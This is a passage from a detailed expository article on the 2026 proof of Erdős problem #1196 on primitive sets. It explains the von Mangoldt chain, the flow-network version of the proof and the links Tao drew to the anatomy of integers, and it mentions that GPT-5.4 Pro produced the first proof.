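The natural next step was to use more than two prime factors. In a comment on Bloom's page for #1196, Lichtman described his long-standing plan to repeat the construction k times. This would give a nested sequence of L-primitive sets that together take account of the k largest prime factors of each member.

The plan led to an optimisation problem involving a k-dimensional integral. The 2022 proof is the case k = 1, where the only variable is v. The solution is then immediate, because the worst case fills the smallest values of v first. With several variables, no single order of filling exists. Lichtman wrote that the general problem seemed quite complicated. He had periodically asked Noam Brown at OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners at DeepMind, with mixed results for small k.

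## The von Mangoldt function and its new use

Lichtman planned to bring in the second-largest prime factor, then the third, and so on. The 2026 proof instead uses all the prime factors at once, with the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for counting primes since the nineteenth century.

### The function and its identity

The von Mangoldt function, written Λ (capital lambda), equals log p at every power of a prime p and 0 at every other number. The prime itself counts as a power, but 1 does not.

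| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λ(n) | 0 | log 2 | log 3 | log 2 | log 5 | 0 | log 7 | log 2 | log 3 | 0 | log 11 | 0 |

The value at 8 is log 2 and not log 8, which looks odd at first. The reason is the following identity, which holds for every n:

the sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n equals log n.

To prove it, write n as a product of prime powers. If a prime p appears k times in n, then the powers of p that divide n are p, p², ..., p^k. Each of these k powers contributes log p, so together they contribute k log p = log(p^k). Adding this up over all the primes in n gives log n. For example, the divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Only 2, 3 and 4 are prime powers, and they contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

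The identity is another form of the theorem that every whole number factorises into primes in only one way. It means that n is the product of its primes, with each prime p appearing as many times as there are positive powers of p that divide n. No prime can appear more often than this in any factorisation of n, because p^k divides n whenever p appears k times. So if any prime appeared less often, the product would be less than n.

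The identity fails in number systems where factorisation is not unique. A standard example uses only the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21. Here 9, 21 and 49 all count as primes, because 3 and 7 are missing. So 441 has two factorisations, 9 × 49 and 21 × 21. The prime powers that divide it are 9, 49, 21 and 21² = 441, and their contributions add up to log 9 + log 49 + log 21 + log 21, which is twice log 441.

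Λ is the only function that satisfies the identity for the ordinary whole numbers. Taking n = 1 gives Λ(1) = 0, and each later value Λ(n) is log n minus the values of Λ at the smaller divisors of n. So Λ(4) = log 4 − log 2 = log 2, and Λ(6) = log 6 − log 2 − log 3 = 0. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mangoldt function* gives the general solution, an instance of Möbius inversion, which is the usual way to recover a function from its sums over divisors.

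### Its usual work in counting primes

Around 1850, Pafnuty Chebyshev studied ψ(x), the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to x. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, with roughly one in every log t integers near t being prime, but each prime p has weight log p, so ψ(x) stays close to x. For example, ψ(100) is about 94.0 and ψ(1,000) is about 996.7. The prime number theorem, which says that there are about x/log x primes up to x, is equivalent to ψ(x)/x tending to 1.

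The function is named after Hans von Mangoldt. In *Zu Riemanns Abhandlung 'Ueber die Anzahl der Primzahlen unter einer gegebenen Grösse'* (1895), a paper on Bernhard Riemann's 1859 memoir about counting primes, he rigorously proved an exact formula for ψ(x) in terms of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The first proofs of the prime number theorem followed a year later.

For s > 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n. Its connection with Λ comes directly from the identity. Differentiating ζ(s) term by term and changing the sign gives the sum of log n/n^s. Now replace log n by the sum of Λ(q) over the divisors of n, and write n = qm. The double sum splits into the sum of Λ(q)/q^s multiplied by the sum of 1/m^s, which is ζ(s) again. Therefore

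the sum of Λ(q)/q^s over all q = −ζ'(s)/ζ(s).

Von Mangoldt's formula requires complex values of s, because that is where the zeros are. Alexeev and colleagues use the series only for real s greater than 1, so their proof of #1196 doesn't involve the zeros.

The proof does need one estimate about primes, a second theorem of Mertens:

the sum of Λ(q)/q over all q up to x is log x + O(1).

O(1) denotes a quantity that stays within fixed bounds for every x. This estimate also follows from the identity. The sum of log n over all n from 1 to N is log N!, or about N log N − N. By the identity, Λ(q) appears in this sum once for each multiple of q up to N, so about N/q times. The total is therefore about N times the sum of Λ(q)/q. Rounding N/q down to a whole number changes the total by at most ψ(N), which Chebyshev showed is at most a fixed multiple of N. Dividing by N then shows that the sum of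 Λ(q)/q is log N + O(1).

For x = 12 the sum is 1.913, while log 12 is 2.485. The difference is −0.572, already close to its limiting value of −γ, or −0.577. In the 1935 argument, γ appears in the factor e^γ, which remains however large the numbers are. Here γ is only subtracted from log x, so its relative effect disappears as x grows. A comment on Bloom's page for #1196 makes a similar point, that the extra constants of earlier approaches disappear because Λ satisfies an exact identity at each number and also has the right total size.

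### Turning the identity into a random process

If we divide both sides of the identity by log n, we get

the sum of Λ(q)/log n over all divisors q of n equals 1, for every n ≥ 2.

The terms are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Alexeev and colleagues define the von Mangoldt chain as the random process that moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. Once it reaches 1, it stays there.

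An equivalent way to carry out a step is to choose a prime factor p of n and then remove some copies of it. If p appears k times in the prime factorization of n, it is chosen with probability k log p/log n, which is its share of log n. The number of copies removed is between 1 and k, with each number equally likely.

From 12, the chain can make three moves:

- to 4, with probability log 3/log 12 = 0.442, by removing 3;
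- to 6, with probability log 2/log 12 = 0.279, by removing 2;
- to 3, with probability log 2/log 12 = 0.279, by removing 4.

From 4 it goes to 2 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. From 6 it goes to 2 with probability log 3/log 6 = 0.613 and to 3 with probability log 2/log 6 = 0.387. Multiplying along each route gives the probability of every run from 12:

| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12, 3, 1 | 0.279 |
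| 12, 4, 2, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 4, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 6, 2, 1 | 0.171 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1 | 0.108 |

The largest-prime chain always produces the second of these runs, 12, 4, 2, 1.

The change matters for the set {3, 6}, for example. The largest-prime chain always goes from 6 to 2, so the 1935 argument applies even to this set. The von Mangoldt chain, started at 6, hits 6 with probability 1 and then goes to 3 with probability 0.387. The sum of the hitting probabilities is 1.387, so the bound of 1 fails for {3, 6}, as it should, because 3 divides 6.

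More generally, whenever m divides n, the chain has a positive probability of getting from n to m, because it can remove the extra primes one at a time. A bound based on this chain can therefore use the whole primitivity condition, so Lichtman's limit of 1.781 for arguments based on the largest-prime chain doesn't apply.

The two processes are still similar for many numbers. From 202 = 2 × 101, the largest-prime chain always removes 101, while the von Mangoldt chain removes 101 with probability 0.869 and 2 otherwise. But as Tao explains, always removing the largest prime over repeated steps increasingly favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, a bias that the von Mangoldt chain removes. Because of this bias, the largest-prime chain gives 64 more than seven times its Erdős weight.

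The chain moves from nq to n with probability Λ(q)/log(nq), which depends on q and the size of n but not on the prime factors of n. So if the hitting masses of the multiples of n depend only on their size, the mass that reaches n depends only on the size of n. This is necessary because the weight 1/(n log n) depends only on the size of n.

### Jumping over a layer

Unlike the largest-prime chain, this chain can skip a layer, because Λ is positive at higher prime powers such as 4, 8 and 9 as well as at the primes. From 12, for example, it can remove both 2s at once and go directly to 3. Since 12 has three prime factors, counting repeats, and 3 has one, this move skips the layer N_2, whose only members that divide 12 are 4 and 6. For a chain starting at 12, the hitting probabilities of the primitive set {4, 6} therefore add up to only 0.721, and the remaining 0.279 is wasted.

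The waste is small for large numbers. Averaged over the integers near a large n, the probability that the next step removes a higher prime power is about 0.755/log n, where the constant is the sum of log p/(p(p − 1)) over all primes p. This probability is roughly 5.5% when n is a million and 0.3% when n is 10^100. Jumps therefore don't prevent a proof of #1196, which concerns only the limit for large numbers. Alexeev and colleagues modify the chain to rule out jumps in problems where small numbers matter or where every run has to stop at a particular layer.

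An obvious repair is to remove only one prime at a time, choosing p with probability k log p/log n if it appears k times in n. These probabilities also add up to 1, and the process cannot jump over a layer. From 12 it goes to 6 with probability 0.558 and to 4 with probability 0.442. But now the probability of moving from np to n depends on how many times p already divides n. Comparing two moves that both remove a 2, from numbers of nearly the same size, shows the difference:

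| Rule for each step | Probability of 64 → 32 | Probability of 66 → 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest prime | 1 | 0 |
| Remove a random prime, all equally likely | 1 | 0.333 |
| Remove one prime, weighted by its share of log n | 1 | 0.165 |
| Remove a prime power, by the von Mangoldt rule | 0.167 | 0.165 |

Only the von Mangoldt rule gives the two moves almost the same probability. It also allows jumps from 64 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which take up probability that the other rules give to 32.

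A comment on Bloom's page gives an explicit invariant weight for the one-prime process. It is smaller than 1/(n log n) by a factor of about k! for each prime that appears k times in n. For 64 = 2^6, that factor is 720, so this weight doesn't immediately give #1196. Later comments point out that the process has many invariant weights, and one should be close to 1/(n log n), though it may have no neat formula. The one-prime process might therefore also lead to a proof, but a messier one.

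### What had been overlooked

According to Scientific American, the model used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that no one had thought to apply to this type of question. This is accurate if "formula" means the identity for Λ. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains a proof of that identity, and Mathlib's *The von Mangoldt Function* calls it the "classical summation property" of Λ.

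Kevin Barreto, one of the 2026 paper's eight authors, instead saw the Markov chain technique as the creative step, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. He said mathematicians had overlooked it despite years of work on the problem. They had not used it explicitly on Erdős sums, but random chains were not new either. Lubell's 1966 argument is easily rewritten as one, and the largest-prime chain was implicit in work on primitive sets from 1935 onwards. According to a comment on Bloom's page, removing a random prime is also implicit in an identity of Olivier Ramaré, which number theorists use to study multiplicative functions on short intervals. The literature on primitive sets had not combined a random chain of divisors with probabilities that come from Λ.

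Lichtman suggests that the combination was easy to miss partly because the weights in #1196 look "odd and unmotivated", as the definition of Λ does to students who meet it for the first time. The weights look less arbitrary if we start from the process. Suppose we want to remove q from n with probability w(q)/C(n), where w(q) is a weight that depends only on q, and C(n) is the total weight of the divisors of n. C(n) should depend only on the size of n, so that the calculation doesn't involve the prime factors of n. We can try C(n) = log n, since log n appears in the weight 1/(n log n). The weights w(q) must then add up to log n over the divisors of every n, and Λ is the only function with that property.

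## The proof step by step

The von Mangoldt chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. To prove #1196, we start this chain from many numbers at once and choose the starting masses so that every n from x up to some large limit X has a hitting mass of exactly 1/(n log n). The total starting mass is at most about 1, and no primitive set between x and X can have an Erdős sum larger than this total. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof, and Alexeev and colleagues reworked it into the form given here.

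Below, W(n) is the Erdős weight 1/(n log n). Sums over q include every whole number q ≥ 2, but only prime powers contribute, because Λ(q) is 0 for all other q.

### Reducing to a finite set

A chain that moves down through divisors has to begin somewhere, and the recursion for hitting masses works from the largest numbers down. So the first step is to put a ceiling on the set. Given a primitive set A whose members are all at least x, keep only the members up to X. What remains is still primitive, and as X grows, its Erdős sum rises towards f(A):

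f(A) = the limit of f(A ∩ [x, X]) as X tends to infinity,

where A ∩ [x, X] is the set of members of A from x to X. If each of these finite sums is at most 1 + C/log x, with the same constant C for every X, then f(A) is too. From here on, all members of A lie between x and X.

### The weight 1/(n log n) is sub-invariant

Suppose that every multiple of m above m itself carries its Erdős weight and takes one step of the chain. Some of that mass lands on m. The amount that lands there is never more than the Erdős weight of m:

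the sum of W(mq) Λ(q)/log(mq) over all q is at most W(m), for every m ≥ 2.

A weight with this property is sub-invariant for the chain. If we write out W and multiply both sides by m log m, the inequality becomes

log m × the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(mq)) over all q ≤ 1,

where log² means the square of the logarithm.

The direction of the inequality matters because the construction in the next step would need a negative starting mass at m if more than W(m) could land there. Tao's blog post about the proof prints the general definition of sub-invariance with the inequality reversed, but the paper states it correctly.

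The sum is awkward because m and q appear together inside a squared logarithm. An integral separates them. For every a greater than 1,

1/log² a = the integral of u a^(−u) from u = 0 to infinity,

and if a = mq, then a^(−u) is simply m^(−u) times q^(−u). All the terms are positive, so we can add up over q first and integrate afterwards. This gives

the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(mq)) = the integral of u m^(−u) D(u) from u = 0 to infinity,

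where D(u) is the sum of Λ(q)/q^(1+u) over all q. This is the series for −ζ'(s)/ζ(s) at s = 1 + u. Everything now depends on how large D(u) can be, and Alexeev and colleagues use the bounds

D(u) ≤ log 2/(2^u − 1) ≤ 1/u.

At u = 1, the three quantities are about 0.570, 0.693 and 1. The cruder bound, 1/u, is enough to finish this step because it cancels the factor u in the integral. This leaves the integral of m^(−u), which is 1/log m. Multiplying by log m gives 1, as required.

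The two bounds themselves still need a proof. The inequality between log 2/(2^u − 1) and 1/u holds because 2^u is at least 1 + u log 2. The bound on D(u) comes from the Dirichlet eta function,

η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + ...

The derivative of log η(s) at s = 1 + u is log 2/(2^u − 1) − D(u), so the bound holds if η never decreases for s above 1.

Several proofs of this are known, and Tao gives a short one that uses probability. For each s, let X_s be a gamma variable of shape s, which is a random positive number with density proportional to t^(s−1) e^(−t). Then η(s) is the average value of 1/(1 + e^(−X_s)). Adding an independent gamma variable of shape r to X_s produces a gamma variable of shape s + r. Since the added variable is positive and 1/(1 + e^(−t)) increases with t, η(s + r) is at least η(s).

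To see how much room the inequality leaves, take m = 4. With the sharper bound on D(u), the estimate for the left-hand side is

2/3² + 2/4² + 2/5² + ..., which is about 0.79.

The actual value is about 0.71. So if all larger multiples of 4 carry their Erdős weights, 4 receives about 0.128 in one step, while its own weight is 0.180. For a general m = 2^z, where z need not be a whole number, the same calculation gives the sum of z/(z + j)² over j = 1, 2, 3, ..., which is at most z/(z + 1/2).

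| m | log m × the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(mq)) | Estimate from the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The values tend to 1 as m grows. For large numbers, one step of the chain therefore reproduces the Erdős weights almost perfectly.

### Choosing the starting masses

We want each n from x to X to have a hitting mass of W(n). Some of that mass arrives from multiples of n, and the starting mass b(n) supplies the rest:

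b(n) = W(n) − the sum of W(nq) Λ(q)/log(nq) over all q from 2 to X/n.

This applies for n from x to X, and b(n) is 0 for all other n. By sub-invariance, the full sum over all q is at most W(n). The sum here stops at X/n, so it is no larger than the full sum, and b(n) is therefore never negative.

To check that these masses do what we want, work downwards from X. A number n above X/2 has no larger multiple up to X, so nothing arrives from above and h(n) = b(n) = W(n). Now take a smaller n and suppose that all its larger multiples up to X already have hitting masses equal to their Erdős weights. The recursion for hitting masses gives

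h(n) = b(n) + the sum of W(nq) Λ(q)/log(nq) over q from 2 to X/n = W(n),

because the sum that b(n) subtracts is the same as the sum that the recursion adds. Continuing in this way, we reach x with every hitting mass correct. The chain then carries the mass on down to 1, but its hitting masses below x play no part in the proof.

For example, if x = 5 and X = 12, the only steps that stay within this range are from 10 to 5 and from 12 to 6, so only 5 and 6 receive mass from above.

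| n | Erdős weight | Mass arriving from multiples | Starting mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.124 | 0.013 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.084 |
| 7 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 9 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 11 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 12 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |

The starting masses add up to 0.494, slightly less than the total Erdős weight of 0.516.

### Using primitivity

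A run of the chain meets a primitive set at most once, so the hitting masses of the members of A add up to at most the total starting mass. These hitting masses are the members' Erdős weights. Therefore

f(A) = the sum of h(a) over all a in A ≤ the sum of b(n) over all n from x to X.

The proof uses the primitivity of A only here. The starting masses depend on x and X but not on A, so the same masses work for every primitive set in the range. The only remaining step is to show that the masses total at most about 1.

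In the small case, no primitive set of integers from 5 to 12 can have an Erdős sum above 0.494. The largest possible sum is 0.439, for the set {5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11}. The difference of 0.055 is the mass that misses this set by starting at 10 and going directly to 2, or by starting at 12 and going to 4 or 3. All eight integers together have a sum of 0.516, which exceeds the limit, but they are not a primitive set because 5 divides 10 and 6 divides 12.

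### Adding up the starting masses

All the mass starts at or above x and ends at 1. Since the chain only moves down, each run crosses from at least x to below x exactly once. So the total starting mass equals the total mass that crosses x, and we can compute it from the crossing steps alone.

In symbols, this is a cancellation between two sums. A number r with mass W(r) sends W(r) Λ(q)/log r, or Λ(q)/(r log² r), to r/q. By the von Mangoldt identity, the amounts that r sends to all its possible destinations add up to its whole weight:

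W(r) = the sum of Λ(q)/(r log² r) over all q that divide r.

Adding up the first term of b(n), which is W(n), therefore counts every step that begins between x and X. Adding up the terms that b(n) subtracts counts every step that begins in this range and also ends in it. After the subtraction, only the steps that end below x are left:

total starting mass = the sum of Λ(q)/(r log² r) over all r from x to X and all q dividing r with r/q < x.

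The identity therefore makes the probabilities of the chain add up to 1 and makes this cancellation exact.

In the small case, all the mass at 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11 crosses below 5 in one step, which accounts for 0.439. About 30% of the mass at 10 moves to 5, about 28% of the mass at 12 moves to 6, and the rest of the mass at both crosses below 5. The crossings from 10 and 12 add up to 0.055, so the total is 0.494, as before.

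### Estimating the crossings

We now sort the crossings by where they land. A step that lands on n, with n below x, must start from some nq that is at least x, so q is at least x/n. We can also drop the condition that nq is at most X, since this only adds positive terms. This gives

f(A) ≤ the sum over all n < x of (1/n) × S(n),

where S(n) is the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over all q ≥ 2 that are at least x/n.

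To estimate S(n), we use Mertens' theorem that the sum of Λ(q)/q over q up to t is log t + O(1). On average, then, Λ(q) behaves as if it were 1, and we can compare S(n) with an integral that has a simple value:

the integral of 1/(t log²(nt)) from t = y to infinity = 1/log(ny).

If the sum starts at y = x/n, then ny = x and the integral equals 1/log x for every n. A small n receives mass from above x only through large q, while an n just below x can also receive it through small q, but the two totals are nearly equal.

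The error in replacing the sum by the integral is also small. Between any two points y and t, the sum of Λ(q)/q differs from log t − log y by at most some fixed constant K. The factor 1/log²(nq) decreases steadily as q grows, so the total error is at most K times its largest value, or K/log²(ny). Here ny is at least x, so the error is at most K/log² x. If n is above x/2, the sum starts at q = 2, which is beyond x/n, and this only makes the main term smaller. For every n below x, therefore,

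S(n) ≤ 1/log x + O(1/log² x).

It remains to add up over n. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is log x + O(1), so

f(A) ≤ (log x + O(1)) × (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x).

This proves #1196. When x is a million, the reciprocals add up to about 14.39 and log x is about 13.82, so the main term is their ratio, about 1.042. The excess over 1 comes from the O(1) in the sum of reciprocals.

The estimate also shows that each n below x receives a mass of about 1/(n log x) from crossings, so the mass is spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. If x is a million, about half of the mass lands below a thousand.

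If we keep the upper limit X instead of dropping it, the same calculation replaces 1/log x by 1/log x − 1/log X. For primitive sets whose members all lie between x and X, the bound becomes

f(A) ≤ 1 − log x/log X + O(1/log x).

For example, the integers from x to x^e have a total Erdős weight of about 1, and a primitive set among them has a sum of at most about 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. The sum of a primitive set between x and X can come close to 1 only if log X is many times larger than log x.

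### Why no factor of e^γ appears

Euler's constant γ appears in both sums in the last step. The sum of 1/n over n below x is about log x + γ, and the sum of Λ(q)/q over q up to t is about log t − γ. After division by log x, γ contributes only to the O(1/log x) error.

The factor e^γ in the 1935 argument comes from Mertens' product theorem, which the new proof doesn't use because it doesn't measure the density of numbers without small prime factors. The new proof also doesn't replace log P(a) with log a. The hitting mass of each a is exactly 1/(a log a), whether a is a prime or a power of 2.

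The proof uses Mertens' theorem on the sum of Λ(q)/q only in this estimate of the crossings. It also uses the bound on D(u), another fact about primes, but only to show that the starting masses are not negative.

### The same proof as a flow network

According to Tao, the Markov chain arguments become very short when one rewrites them as flow networks. A flow network is a graph whose arrows carry amounts of flow. Here the points are the whole numbers, and for each n and each prime power q there is an arrow from nq to n that carries

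W(nq) Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

This is the mass that moves from nq to n in one step if nq has its Erdős weight. Each arrow now has a fixed amount, and there are no longer any runs, starting points or hitting masses.

The flow out of a number n ≥ 2 is the sum of Λ(q)/(n log² n) over the divisors q of n. By the von Mangoldt identity this is exactly 1/(n log n). The flow into n is 1/n times the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over all q. The estimate from the previous step, with the sum starting at q = 2, gives

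flow into n = 1/(n log n) + O(1/(n log² n)).

Inflow and outflow are therefore nearly equal for large n. Tao calls the difference between them the divergence at n. The sum of 1/(n log² n) over all n ≥ x is about 1/log x, so the divergences at any set of numbers above x add up to O(1/log x).

The discrete divergence theorem is a simple piece of bookkeeping. Take a finite set Ω of points in the network and add up inflow minus outflow over all of them. An arrow between two points of Ω counts once as inflow and once as outflow, so it cancels. Only the arrows that cross the boundary of Ω remain:

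the sum of (inflow − outflow) over Ω = flow entering Ω from outside − flow leaving Ω.

For #1196, let Ω consist of all divisors of members of A that are at least x. Since A is finite, so is Ω. For example, if x = 5 and A = {12, 18, 20}, then

Ω = {5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 18, 20}.

By the divergence theorem, the flows entering and leaving Ω differ by O(1/log x). We can compare one flow with f(A) and the other with 1.

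All the flow into a member a of A comes from outside Ω. Otherwise some proper multiple aq would be in Ω, so aq would divide a member b of A. Then a would also divide the larger number b, which can't happen in a primitive set. The flow entering Ω is therefore at least the total inflow of the members of A, which is f(A) with an error of O(1/log x). In the example, the arrow from 24 to 12 enters Ω because 24 divides none of 12, 18 and 20. If we added 24 to A, the set would no longer be primitive, and this arrow would lie inside Ω and cancel.

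If an arrow from n to n/q leaves Ω, then n/q must be below x, because n divides a member of A and so n/q does too. In the example, the arrows leaving Ω include those from 12 to 4 and 3, from 18 to 2 and from 20 to 4, and all of them end below 5. The flow leaving Ω is therefore at most the total flow from numbers at or above x to numbers below x. This total is the crossing sum from the first version of the proof, without the upper limit X, so it is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

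Putting these facts together gives

f(A) ≤ flow entering Ω + O(1/log x) ≤ flow leaving Ω + O(1/log x) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

A comment on Bloom's page for #1196 describes the network as a dual certificate for the conjecture. Chain/antichain duality implies that a suitable distribution of mass over chains exists, and the network gives it up to an error of O(1/log x). The network's definition doesn't involve A, which enters only when we choose Ω.

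The flow version doesn't need the starting masses or the induction that computes the hitting masses. It doesn't need sub-invariance either, so it avoids the integral, the zeta function and the eta function. The divergence at each n only has to be small, whether inflow or outflow is larger. The only facts about primes it still uses are Mertens' theorem and the von Mangoldt identity.

The Markov chain version doesn't need exact sub-invariance either. Suppose we knew only that the mass arriving at n is at most W(n) + O(1/(n log² n)). Some b(n) might then be negative, but we could replace those with 0. Every hitting mass would still be at least W(n), and the total starting mass would rise by only O(1/log x). Exact sub-invariance matters in problems such as #164, where the bound has no error term to absorb any excess.

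It also leads to a general inequality with no error term, which Alexeev and colleagues call the cut-capacity inequality. It applies to any downward chain with a sub-invariant weight, and to any set S of numbers that contains no absorbing state. If each number in S starts with mass equal to its weight, then for every primitive set A, the total weight of the members of A in S is at most the mass that leaves S in one step. For example, when S is the integers from 5 to 12, the von Mangoldt chain with the Erdős weights again gives 0.494. Taking S to be all the integers from x upwards gives #1196.

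## The link between the anatomy of integers and Markov processes

The von Mangoldt chain breaks a number into factors when run downwards, and when run upwards from 1 it builds random numbers whose prime factors follow the same statistical laws as those of typical large integers. Terence Tao saw this as a link between the anatomy of integers and the theory of Markov processes that matters beyond #1196.

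### Hardy and Ramanujan's theorem

The anatomy of integers is the study of how many prime factors a typical large number has, how large the largest one is, and how often a number has no small prime factors or no large ones. The course notes *Anatomy of Integers and Random Permutations Course Lecture Notes* cover these questions and apply the answers to other problems, such as how many different numbers appear in a large multiplication table.

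G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan proved that a number n usually has about log log n prime factors. More exactly, for any fixed percentage, however small, the share of integers n up to N whose number of prime factors differs from log log n by more than that percentage tends to 0 as N grows. The theorem holds whether or not one counts repeated factors, as *Asymptotic behavior of large prime factors* notes. For n equal to a million, log log n is about 2.6.

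The theorem is about fixed integers, and a Markov chain adds a process in which an integer gains or loses factors.

### What Tao claimed

Tao wrote in the discussion of #1196 in April 2026 that the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently highlighted a tighter connection" between the anatomy of integers and Markov processes than anyone had made explicit before. He added that, in retrospect, one could recognise "hints and precursors" in the literature. He thought the connection would be a meaningful contribution to the anatomy of integers, well beyond this one problem.

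The Decoder called this a "previously undescribed connection", which is a stronger claim than Tao's. He had said that the connection was tighter than previous work had made explicit, and that parts of it were already in the literature.

Tao later revised his description, coming to regard flow networks as the basic object and Markov chains as secondary. This fits the short proof of #1196, which needs only the amounts on the arrows and no random runs. He also noted that people had done much of the analysis. His May 2026 blog post credits the AI-assisted proofs with the switch to the von Mangoldt chain, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". The eight authors still wrote their paper mainly in terms of Markov chains, which they considered natural and possibly more flexible for later applications.

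### Running the chain upwards

To reverse a downward chain, one needs an invariant weight ν, so that the amounts arriving at n from its multiples add up to ν(n). Dividing each amount by ν(n) gives shares that add up to 1, and we can use these as the probabilities of moving up from n. For the von Mangoldt chain, the probability of moving from n to nq is then

(ν(nq)/ν(n)) × Λ(q)/log(nq).

The Erdős weight 1/(n log n) is not quite suitable because it is only sub-invariant. The shares add up to less than 1, so the upward chain must terminate with the remaining probability. Alexeev and colleagues handle this by adding an absorbing state, ∞. An exactly invariant weight would not require this state.

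Tao conjectured that an invariant weight close to 1/(n log n) exists, and George Lowther proved it. Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto then independently found a formula. They set ν(1) = 1 and, for n > 1,

ν(n) = the integral of log n/(ζ(s) n^s) from s = 1 to infinity.

To check that ν is invariant, take the mass that arrives at n from nq. The factor log(nq) in ν(nq) cancels the one in the transition probability, which leaves the integral of Λ(q)/(ζ(s) n^s q^s). Now add up over q. The sum of Λ(q)/q^s is −ζ'(s)/ζ(s), so the total is

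the integral of (−ζ'(s)/ζ(s)²) n^(−s) from s = 1 to infinity.

The expression in brackets is the derivative of 1/ζ(s). Integration by parts moves the derivative onto n^(−s), which produces the factor log n and gives ν(n). The boundary terms vanish because 1/ζ(s) tends to 0 as s tends to 1, and n^(−s) tends to 0 as s grows. For n = 1, the integral is the total rise of 1/ζ(s) from 0 to 1, which agrees with ν(1) = 1.

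Now start the upward chain at 1. The probability that it ever hits n is exactly ν(n), by induction. If this holds for all smaller numbers, then the chain arrives at n from n/q with probability

ν(n/q) × (ν(n)/ν(n/q)) × Λ(q)/log n = ν(n) Λ(q)/log n,

and by the von Mangoldt identity these add up to ν(n). A run of the upward chain is also a divisibility chain, so it meets a primitive set at most once. For every primitive set A, therefore,

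the sum of ν(a) over all members a of A is at most 1.

This inequality has no error term and no condition on the size of the members.

The same calculation gives the probabilities for running the chain backwards. Among the upward runs that pass through n, the number just before n is n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, which is also the probability that a downward step from n goes to n/q. For example, half of the upward runs that reach 4 come from 2, and the other half come directly from 1.

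The largest-prime chain can also be reversed. The reversed chain starts at 1 and multiplies by the smallest prime factor of a random integer, then by the next smallest, and so on. It hits n with probability equal to the density of Erdős's family L_n, so the argument gives his 1935 bound with the factor e^γ. Once this chain has reached 3, it can never multiply by 2, whereas the upward von Mangoldt chain can multiply by any prime at any stage.

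### From ν back to #1196

To get #1196 from the exact inequality, we need to know how close ν(n) is to 1/(n log n). Substitute s = 1 + u with u = t/log n. The ratio of the two weights becomes

n log n × ν(n) = the integral of t e^(−t) / (u ζ(1+u)) from t = 0 to infinity.

Since t e^(−t) has integral 1, the ratio is a weighted average of 1/(u ζ(1+u)). The quantity u ζ(1+u) tends to 1 as u tends to 0, and it increases with u, which is equivalent to the bound D(u) ≤ 1/u. So the ratio is always below 1 and rises towards 1 as n grows.

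| n | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν(n) divided by 1/(n log n) | 0.397 | 0.677 | 0.805 | 0.924 | 0.995 |

For small u, u ζ(1+u) is about 1 + γu, and the average of t under the weight t e^(−t) is 2. The ratio is therefore about 1 − 2γ/log n for large n. If all members of A are at least x, each Erdős weight is at most ν(a) divided by the ratio at x, and so

f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

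When x is a million, dividing by the ratio gives an upper bound of about 1.08. Nat Sothanaphan, working with GPT, obtained γ in place of 2γ from a variant of the downward proof, so the exact inequality doesn't give the best known error term.

The sum of ν over a layer N_k is less than 1, because some runs jump over the layer. Barreto's weight for the process that removes one prime at a time sums to exactly 1 over each layer, according to a comment on Bloom's page. The calculation ends in the integral of u^k e^(−u)/k! over all positive u, the same Poisson integral that makes f(N_k) tend to 1. But this weight is too small at numbers with repeated prime factors to give #1196 directly.

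The weight ν is not the only invariant one, as an example from Sawin shows. Every divisor of a squarefree number (one that no prime divides twice) is also squarefree, so a von Mangoldt chain that starts at a squarefree number never leaves the squarefree numbers. An invariant weight for the chain restricted to these numbers therefore remains invariant for the whole chain if we give all other numbers weight 0. In Tao's explanation, different invariant weights correspond to different ways of feeding mass in from infinity.

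### The zeta process

A second construction yields the formula for ν without any need to guess it. It starts from the zeta distribution, which for a fixed s > 1 gives the number n the probability 1/(ζ(s) n^s). For s = 2, the number 1 has probability 0.61 and 2 has probability 0.15. As s decreases towards 1, the distribution shifts to larger numbers, and log n is typically of the order of 1/(s − 1).

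Under this distribution the exponents of different primes are independent. This follows from Euler's product formula, which writes ζ(s) as the product of 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all primes p. The prime p appears exactly k times with probability

p^(−ks) (1 − p^(−s)).

One set of random clocks can produce the zeta distributions for all s at once, with s treated as time. Each prime p has an infinite sequence of clocks, and each clock rings once, independently of all the others. The probability that a given clock has not rung by time s is p^(−s). Its ringing time is therefore exponentially distributed with rate log p, so clocks for larger primes tend to ring earlier.

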